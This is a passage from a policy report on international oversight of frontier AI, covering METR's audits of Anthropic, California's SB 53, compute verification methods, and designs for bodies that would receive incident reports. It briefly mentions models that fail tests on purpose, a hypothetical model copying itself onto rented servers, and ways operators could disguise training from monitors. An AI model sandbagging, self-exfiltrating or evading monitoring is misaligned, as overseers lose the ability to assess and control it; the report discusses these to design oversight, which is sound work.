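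Jurkovic and colleagues had only a document, so they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but not whether the evidence was accurate. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and it falls short of AAL-1, which includes tests of the model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its own conclusions before publication. Still, a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers don't know how many harsher reviews a company might have blocked.

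Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, describes a much closer arrangement, which gives a METR team roughly the same access as employees. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic compares this to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. It can't veto what METR publishes, and can require redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

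The first results, published on 5 November, show that much still depends on redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that other developers could use it to speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Even with access to the evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

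On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The point about the threshold is probably more useful to a government, since an early warning only helps while the risk is still low. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, also disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

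Readers of a heavily redacted assessment have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's. But Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Cotra argues that outsiders could then tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and that competitors could copy safety methods that work but are legally and socially awkward to share in private. The second argument conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since a detail that helps a rival monitor its agents could also help it build better ones. Governments could avoid part of this conflict by receiving the full version in confidence, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some regulators.

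One auditor working at several companies can also make their reports easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redactions affected its conclusions. An international body would learn more from a yearly assessment like this than from the companies' separate reports on themselves. But all four took part voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could have stayed out.

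### Checking compliance in California

California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek fines. The law does not require an outside audit, so someone has to find false statements another way.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how to put California's SB 53 into practice. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies are supposed to verify the claims. The study treats the law as a first step and concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

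Singer and colleagues also expect that early choices, such as how detailed a company's safety framework must be, will affect how California manages risk for years. Detail matters for enforcement because an inspector can't check a vague commitment, such as a promise to monitor internal agents "appropriately". If the company instead says that a person reviews every serious alert within a day, the inspector can ask for the records. California's early choices will probably spread, since New York and Illinois have already modelled frameworks on SB 53.

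The study's list of contributors shows how few people can do this work. One of its writers has since joined the state office that receives SB 53 reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and industry. This is sensible, but for the next few years it would shrink a very small pool of experts.

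#### Whistleblowers

The people who built a hidden cluster can reveal it to auditors, who otherwise wouldn't know to ask about it. Brundage and colleagues therefore include protected reporting channels for staff in their plan for the highest levels of assurance. At AAL-4, they would add bounties for anyone who reveals theft or compute that a company has left out of its accounts. The bounties would have to be large, because an engineer at a leading developer may own millions of dollars of its stock.

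SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A technician who notices an undeclared building full of chips is probably a more valuable witness for checking compute reports, but might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law.

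Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden training run has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If 200 people know, it is about 87%. But each person's chance of reporting depends on where they live, and it could be close to zero, though not quite zero, in a country that treats disclosure as treason. For example, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it to inspectors.

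### Checking another state

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and have in mind uses such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, so states would have to combine weaker methods. As with the company audit that Dean and Larsen propose, verifiers would need to confirm what the declared chips are doing and find any chips the other side has not declared.

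Counting chips helps mainly with the second task. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so a government can estimate a rival's total from production and sales. That total limits the largest training run the rival could attempt, and intelligence agencies can estimate it now without anyone's permission. The estimate is least reliable for smuggled chips and those a country makes itself. Even with a good estimate, a country could hide enough chips for a large training run. If it has about 2 million H100 equivalents and the estimate is accurate to within 10%, it could leave 200,000 out of its declaration unnoticed, about six times the 32,000 that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Chips also wear out, so a government could report working chips as scrap unless inspectors saw the remains.

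Satellites can photograph a large data centre while it is under construction, and infrared sensors can pick up its heat once it is running. Both methods are available today and work well for the biggest sites. But a state could hide a cluster of 32,000 H100s, which would need only about 45 megawatts, in an old factory or next to a smelter that uses far more power. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are working on.

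Power meters inside the building could reveal a little more, though unlike satellites they are still experimental. IFP describes devices that attach to a data centre's existing equipment and record a few measurements, such as power draw, from which analysts infer the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. The power used to serve customers varies more with the time of day. But an operator could disguise training by running dummy calculations while the chips exchange results, and reinforcement learning blurs the pattern because much of it is inference.

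Inspectors on site can count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and see how the machines are connected. If sales records suggest that a country bought 100,000 chips and inspectors find 68,000 at its declared sites, they can ask about the other 32,000. Two governments could arrange visits as soon as they agreed on the terms. But a chip looks the same whatever it is running, so inspectors learn little from a visit about what the chips are used for.

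IFP suggests spot checks, in which an automated system re-runs a small random sample of jobs and compares the results with what the operator declared. If the operator has falsified 1% of its jobs, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The checks would miss a forbidden job run at another site. Another idea is an AI inspector, a system that both sides trust to examine sensitive files, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then wipe its memory. Both ideas are meant to address the fear that inspection exposes secrets, and neither is mature. The AI inspector looks particularly difficult because the two rivals would have to trust the same model, and researchers still struggle to tell whether models behave differently when tested.

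Chips could also produce evidence about their own use. In hardware attestation, a secret key inside the chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, and an inspector can check the signature without seeing the data. Nvidia's Confidential Computing does something like this for customers who don't want to trust the owner of the machines they rent. With more robust versions, inspectors could establish that a particular chip had run only approved programs. They would learn nothing about unregistered chips or older ones without the feature. The technology would also have to withstand tampering by a state that owns the chips and can take them apart. To check for this at AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors destroy a sample of the hardware.

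### The proposed US verification consortium

IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification for AI. No organisation is responsible for making sure that verification technology is ready if governments suddenly need it. IFP proposes a programme to change this in its recommendations 7 to 12.

IFP's proposal centres on an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led jointly by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI industry. It would decide which facts about AI workloads states and companies need to verify and by when, then fund teams to build the tools. Philanthropists could set it up alone, but IFP thinks government involvement is probably crucial, partly because rival companies may not cooperate closely without it.

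Researchers also need hardware they are allowed to break. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. The consortium would pool equipment donated by AI companies and cloud providers in shared testbeds, where teams could tamper with verification devices to find their weaknesses.

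IFP would add prizes for well-defined problems, such as working out from power readings what kind of job is running, and a larger contest in which teams try to cheat each other. Each team would get a cluster of under a megawatt, enough for about 700 H100s, and run real AI work on it under mock agreements. A team could win money by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest is probably the best idea in the programme, because a device that works when everyone cooperates may be useless in a treaty, and it is much better to discover that before a treaty depends on it.

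The consortium would then coordinate a fully verifiable data centre, to show that the separate tools work together at an acceptable cost. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects, each of which American intelligence agencies and others would try to defeat. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would build complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. IFP's precedent is Project Vela, which DARPA's predecessor ran to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. Vela's research on detection began in 1959, four years before the treaty.

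Recommendation 12 covers the period before any of these verification methods work. American intelligence agencies would track foreign AI compute through intercepted communications, human sources, satellites and chip sales. IFP compares this to how the agencies track nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They would still have to look for undeclared sites once the meters work.

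China has little reason to trust equipment from an American consortium whose testers are American spies. IFP separately proposes that the American and Chinese governments prepare verification measures through their existing talks on AI. Brundage and colleagues propose using open-source tools and several independently chosen audit teams at AAL-4. Chinese engineers would probably need to test the devices, and perhaps help design them, well before their government agreed to install any.

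### Why compute is easier to check than capabilities

Compute leaves physical traces that its owner does not fully control. The chip factory has sales records, the grid operator knows the power load, and the data center gives off heat. A government that understates how many chips it has must keep all of this evidence consistent with the false figure. Two rivals can also count the chips in a room and agree on the number.

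Capability tests are much less conclusive when a model fails than when it succeeds. One successful break-in proves that a model can get into a network, but even a thousand failures leave open the possibility that a better-funded test would succeed or that the model failed on purpose. Inspectors have a similar problem when they try to prove that a country has no hidden chips, but global chip production limits how many there could be. Testers have no comparable limit on how much they may have missed.

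Many claims about safety are also too vague to check. Cotra argues that companies' statements about the loss of control over AI are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone tries to certify claims. Vague terms would cause problems in treaties too. Two governments that agreed to build only "well-aligned" models would argue over what the term meant, whereas a limit on the number of chips would be clear to both.

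Intentions are even harder to verify, because they can change without leaving any trace. Inspectors might confirm in March that a country uses most of its chips to serve customers, and its government could decide in April to move them to a training run without first buying or building anything. Continuous metering might reveal the switch within days, but an annual inspection could come after the run had finished.

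## Which institution would receive the reports

After a government collects and checks a report, it still has to decide which other governments may read it. No international body is responsible for receiving and sharing reports on frontier AI. Most proposals for one follow an existing model: a coordinating board like the FSB, an inspecting agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the network of national AI safety institutes, or a private channel between two rival powers like those the United States and the Soviet Union used in the Cold War.

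| | Coordinating board | Inspecting agency | Network of institutes | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Regulators from the largest economies | Any state that joins the treaty | Countries with a testing body | Two governments |
| What they must report | Figures in an agreed format | Chips, data centres and large training runs | Test methods and results | Whatever the two agree on |
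| Who sees it | Member regulators | Agency staff, who send findings to a governing board | The institutes; everyone, for harmless results | The two governments |
| Powers | Peer review | Inspection | None, unless a treaty adds them | None |
| If a member refuses | Public criticism | Referral to the UN Security Council; loss of chip imports in some versions | Others stop sharing with it | The other side stops sharing |

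These designs would have handled the June breach of Australia's Medicare portal differently. With a board, if American law required OpenAI to report the breach, OpenAI would have told an American regulator, which would have told its Australian counterpart. An agency could have required OpenAI to report to it and then warned Australia directly. The American testing institute might have told the Australian one, although passing on warnings about break-ins is quite different from testing models. A US-China channel would not have helped Australia.

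### A board of regulators

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with bodies such as the IMF. It has a small staff in Basel and no legal power over anyone. Members agree on standards by consensus, write them into their own rules and review each other's progress.

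The best precedent is probably a data hub at the Bank for International Settlements, which since 2013 has collected confidential figures from national supervisors on the largest banks' biggest exposures and sources of funding. A supervisor can see only its own banks' books, but the hub's data can show that banks in several countries depend on the same firm. An AI board could compare developers' lists of suppliers in the same way. If four developers relied on one supplier, the board could warn its members without circulating any developer's full list.

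Compliance is the weak part. Banking regulators agreed on the last piece of the Basel III capital rules in 2017 and, after one postponement, set a start date of January 2023. The United States, the EU and Britain all missed it. When a country won't cooperate at all, the FSB can do little except name it publicly. In 2011 it named Libya and Venezuela, neither of which was a major financial centre with much business to lose.

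A board can also pool only the information its members can collect. Bank supervisors can demand a bank's files because the bank needs their permission to operate. No American federal agency has similar power over AI developers, and California's quarterly summaries go to a state emergency office. The American member of an AI board would therefore have very little to share until Congress passed a law. The EU's member would have the most legal authority, but over companies that mostly do their research elsewhere.

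Still, the United States and China have both been members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) since it began, and neither had to admit inspectors to join. A similar board for AI would therefore be much easier to start than an agency that inspects its members.

### An agency with inspectors

The IAEA dates from 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check the declarations. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's 35-country board can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions, as it did on Iran from 2006. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later.

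The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear powers. These five countries open only selected civilian sites to inspectors, and they have vetoes on the Security Council. Copying this arrangement for AI would put the heaviest duties on countries that have no frontier developer and the lightest on the United States and China. An agency meant to find out what frontier developers are doing would need the opposite, so it would have to depart from the NPT model on the point where the great powers have the most reason to object.

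#### Chips in exchange for inspection

Why would any state agree to inspection? Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers that it would get advanced AI chips in return. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes four institutions that could grow out of one another:

1. Governments regulate large training runs at home. Companies first give notice of a run, later submit a risk assessment, and may eventually need approval. They also report on how they use their data centres, and outsiders test their models before release.
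2. An International AI Agency sets common safeguards and monitors whether national regimes follow them. Like the IAEA, it also has a promotional side, which covers research, access to AI and the sharing of benefits.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement bars states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency has certified their regime.
4. The United States and its allies move frontier training into a joint public-private project, which could later make agreements with adversaries.

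Suppose a country with no AI industry wants 20,000 advanced chips for a national data centre. It would pass a law requiring notice of large training runs and show the agency that it enforces the law. The exporter would then ship the chips, each listed in a registry under a unique identifier, and auditors could later visit to check that a random sample was still there. If any were missing, the country might not get its next order.

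Belfield also describes how an auditor could monitor the chips between visits by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen ones. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, so a company could accept the check without exposing its methods.

The reward matters to most countries because they need these chips to both train and run AI models, and few companies sell them. Belfield notes that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

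But the threat of losing imports works only on countries that import chips. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so a chip agreement gives other countries little leverage over the United States. China does import chips, but American export controls have already given it a strong reason to make its own, and a new condition on imports would strengthen that reason. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of the last institution. Chips already delivered also keep working after a country falls out with the agency, so the leverage comes mostly from the threat of withholding the next generation.

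Belfield says the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread across many sites reduced the need for huge clusters. The scheme also depends on governments building on their rules for reporting large training runs, step by step, over years or decades. That process has already gone backwards in the most important country, the United States, which dropped its rule four months after Belfield wrote in September 2024.

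### Safety institutes with the power to stop a training run

Belfield's agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The paper lists ten member countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, plus the EU's AI Office. China was not among them. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but others have to act on the results.

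*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The plan is milder than a general halt because development would otherwise continue.

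Scholefield and colleagues compare the thresholds in earlier treaty proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. Most are far below the thresholds in existing law. The last column uses the same assumptions as the worked example for training runs, which are 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days |
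|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10^23 | Bilge | 100 |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10^26 | US order of 2023; California's SB 53 | 100,000 |

The lowest threshold would require an inspectorate to track everyone who could run one high-end chip for a month, which is unworkable for an agency whose inspectors should be spending their time on perhaps ten companies. The highest threshold would cover few enough developers for the inspectorate to know each one, but it would miss a growing number of capable models as algorithms improved.

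Some of the proposals would also restrict training. Miotti and Wasil would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^24 FLOP. Bilge would set that threshold at 10^23 and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, at 2 × 10^25, just under Bilge's ban. Today's frontier models are well past it, so Bilge's treaty would now have to begin by dealing with products people use every day. Miotti and Wasil would have member states reconsider their threshold at least once a year. Other researchers in the review suggest every couple of months, which seems closer to the speed of the technology but much too fast for treaty negotiations, so a treaty could leave the threshold to a technical committee.

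A bigger difficulty is deciding when to pause. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still not be dangerous, since a model that can answer biology questions may be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would design tests that could settle the matter for a politician, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do the dangerous thing with a model's help. The first half of the argument is now weaker, because a model that recognises a test may fail it on purpose. The proposed trials are still a good idea, though they would be slow.

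Miotti and Wasil reply that developers should have to show their models are safe, instead of governments having to show they are dangerous. This choice would decide most cases because the evidence is now so ambiguous. Almost every run would go ahead if the institutes had to prove danger, but they could stop almost any run if the developer had to prove safety. The American institute would also join foreign institutes in judging American companies, and it's hard to imagine the US government accepting a pause it had voted against.

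Scholefield and colleagues leave out risks to jobs, the environment and global equality because the proposals they reviewed don't directly apply to those risks. The conditional treaty would therefore produce little of the information a government needs to judge how its hospitals or banks would cope with a failure.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The notices were meant to keep a test from being mistaken for an attack, and neither country learned much from them about how the other's missiles worked.

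An AI channel could be just as narrow. Each government might tell the other when one of its developers had lost control of agents that could reach foreign systems, so that the other would not mistake a resulting break-in for a government attack. The two governments might later also share the data centre locations and capability updates that Barnett suggests. Two countries could agree on this far sooner than a hundred could, and most of the leading developers are based in these two.

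However, a channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The design also excludes other countries, such as Australia and Brazil, which would learn only what the US or Chinese government chose to pass on. Both governments have reasons to keep each other's information confidential, since a leak could end the arrangement.

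### Lessons from reactors and epidemics

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country where a nuclear accident happens to notify the countries the accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it. They could agree so quickly in large part because the convention doesn't require countries to accept inspections or reveal weapons secrets.

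In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone would do after one. He looks at what regimes in other fields, where governments worked this out in advance, have in common. The IAEA supplies a common vocabulary for classifying incidents. The International Health Regulations require countries to report signs of an emergency within fixed times. In the United States, a designated agency for each critical sector, such as energy or water, brings together that sector's owners and operators.

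The details of these systems are worth copying, including the expectation that early reports will be wrong. Japan rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 on the seven-level nuclear scale, then raised the rating to 5 and, a month after the accident, to 7. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach was wrong by a similar margin. A common scale would let officials correct an early report by revising a number that every country already understood.

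Under the health regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a possible emergency and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO cannot punish a government that fails to report, but it can act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. It first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. An AI body would also need to be able to act on unofficial reports, because the victim of an attack may notice it before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

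Mengesha warns that AI is a harder case, partly because its incidents can be more difficult to recognise than a reactor accident. A hacking incident might turn into a biosafety one, or a model might copy itself out of a company's network and then do little. Nuclear and health officials also had decades to build trust, and AI may not allow that much time. In experiments where groups must contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster, cooperation collapses when the players don't know where the threshold for disaster is. This is a problem for any plan to have governments meet once AI crosses a capability threshold, because they have not agreed on the thresholds.

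Mengesha's remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry", in which a public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

For example, the scenario might be a model that has copied itself onto rented servers. Under its plan, a cloud provider would shut down suspect accounts within an hour of hearing from the developer. Under the developer's plan, it would spend two days confirming the escape before telling anyone. Each plan looks responsible alone, but together they would give the model two days on the servers. Registry staff could point out this delay before an escape happened.

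A company might earn lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts with good plans. It could also post a bond that it would lose if the trigger in its plan occurred and it did not act. Mengesha expects companies to resist, since vague plans keep their options open when they bargain with regulators. Governments would resist an international version for similar reasons, because a rival could learn from a crisis plan how a country will behave under pressure. A registry that started with developers and cloud providers in a few friendly countries would avoid most of that resistance.

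### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international oversight of frontier AI. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reported that 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it at that point. A day later, its supporters were 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

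*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capabilities cross a threshold. Such an institution would combine a board's work with an agency's, but the proposal leaves open whether it could inspect anything itself.

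The UN could begin that discussion at its Global Dialogue. The July meeting was the first time all UN members had met specifically to discuss AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). But a meeting of almost every country is poorly suited to reading confidential reports, so it would have to delegate that work to a much smaller body.

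On 9 November, seven weeks after the September call, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The governments included Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed the call, but again not the United States or China. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) goes further than the September call on some practical points. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

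The Paris declaration is much weaker on institutions. The September call proposed that UN members explore a new body, but the Paris signatories saw value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This may be because the group of signatories was wider, and companies also had to agree to the wording. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. That criticism is fair, because the declaration sets no deadline for reporting an incident and no penalty for failing to report one, and it leaves open who would receive the report.

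#### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters that the country's relations with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. The plan now has a name, the Manchester Compact, and four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out:

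- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third amount to reporting and auditing. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain has also started working with smaller groups. On 12 November it agreed to deepen cooperation with Norway on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

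The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States and China are both members and it has already created a board of the kind that could receive reports. But it works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or reduce it to the general principle that humans should stay in control. Burnham has not yet said whether the compact would have a secretariat, what exactly a developer would have to report, or what would happen to a country whose developers reported nothing.

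### What the industry has asked for

Some of the pressure for an international system has come from inside AI companies. The July open letter that prompted IFP's report, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to back an international effort, and more than 1,100 of the companies' employees had signed it by early December. The letter is about tools for pacing and does not specify an institution to receive reports, but pacing would need one that rival companies and countries all trusted to say whether everyone had slowed down.

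Four people close to the problem addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised what each wanted. Their views on incidents were surprisingly similar. Bengio, who in July had defended the UN panel's decision to make no recommendations, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about vulnerabilities.

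Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, limited the reporting proposal to incidents "significant to global security". That would keep the number of reports down but would probably exclude incidents as minor as the Medicare breach. Amodei also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. His proposal for a system through which states could assess frontier capabilities and verify each other's commitments is the closest any of the four came to an inspecting agency.

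Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was attacked in July, asked for the most disclosure. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Investigators would learn far more from these than from a summary written by the company at fault. But the July traces would have been enormous, and other attackers can learn from traces of a successful attack. A body that received them would need to release the full version to trusted defenders and a redacted one to everyone else.

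Amodei has written more about national law than about international bodies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. Under these, frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

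The wait could also be useful for reporting, because two or three months would be enough for a foreign institute to read the test results, and perhaps run some tests of its own, before the model started work on its successor. But someone would have to send the institute the results, and Amodei's plan does not require the government to do so.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September essay on the grounds that the industry should not police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A government with the power to block training would partly meet that objection. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also pressing in early September for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight, according to Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Developers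 know the most about what can go wrong, but if they also chose the format of the reports, they could leave out the questions they least wanted to answer.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) would give governments a larger role. It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. For incidents that cross borders, it proposes compatible categories, common reporting fields, a point of contact in each country, secure notification channels that build on existing ones, and joint exercises.

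These proposals resemble a board's telephone list and shared forms, but they would not create a board. They would require few resources and fix a real problem, since Qiao and colleagues found that most of the countries they studied had no stable arrangement for notifying others. Microsoft also proposes that governments recognise each other's tests where the methods are equivalent, so a small country could rely on a British evaluation instead of asking a developer for access it would probably not get. But like the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft would send reports of near misses through a separate, protected channel, so a government outside that channel would learn of the most instructive failures late or not at all.

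### Working without the United States or China

According to Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), the two countries dominate frontier models, compute and applications. Both try to extend their influence by setting standards. Neither signed in September or in Paris. A reporting system that needs both may take a long time to set up, so it matters how much the other countries could do without them.

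An inspecting agency could do very little, because the United States has the largest fleets of chips and would be very unlikely to admit inspectors while China kept them out. Belfield's reward doesn't solve this, since it gives no leverage over the country that designs the chips. The conditional treaty has the same problem, because a vote by the institutes to pause a training run in California would have no effect.

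The other states do have a strong position in chip production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. These governments could pool sales records into a register that gives a decent estimate of how much compute each country had acquired. They would probably not use the same position to punish an American developer, because they would risk American retaliation against their own companies, which also depend on American technology and customers.

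A network of institutes has managed without China so far. Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so a foreign tester can download and examine them without asking, but it would learn nothing about models the developer had kept back. Losing the United States would damage the network far more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration without their government, which suggests that American companies might send some results abroad voluntarily. But the American government could stop them. In June it forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, and it could much more easily order a company not to send a test report to London. The EU can demand information about models on sale in its market, but its power over models used only inside a company is doubtful.

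Incident reporting depends least on the two governments, because victims can report too. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If twenty countries had similar rules and sent the reports to one place, analysts there could notice that the same kind of agent had entered the computer systems of a hospital in Oslo and a ministry in Nairobi. They might not know whose agent it was, since OpenAI took days to recognise its own, but they could warn the other eighteen countries and ask every developer that had signed in Paris whether the agent was theirs.

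A board would be the natural choice to run such a system. It could start with incident reports and the chip register, neither of which would require a country to reveal what its best unreleased model can do. The members should keep the reporting form short and close to what American and European law already requires. American companies could then fill it in without much extra work, and an American or Chinese regulator could adopt it later without accepting an inspector or a ruling from anyone else.

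## Objections from states and firms

Even a modest system of incident reports and chip records depends on companies reporting honestly and governments sharing what they receive. Both have reasons to withhold information, and many of those reasons are the same. For example, a Pentagon official may want less detail in a capability report in case a Chinese spy reads it, and an executive may want less in case a competitor does.

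### Secrecy

A report on an unreleased model could help a competitor even if it contained no technical detail. If other companies learn that a new training method works, they know it is worth spending months to reproduce. Governments have a similar worry about military use. Armed forces buy AI from some of the companies that sell it to the public, so an adversary can learn something about what the American military can do from a frank account of how well a commercial model breaks into networks.

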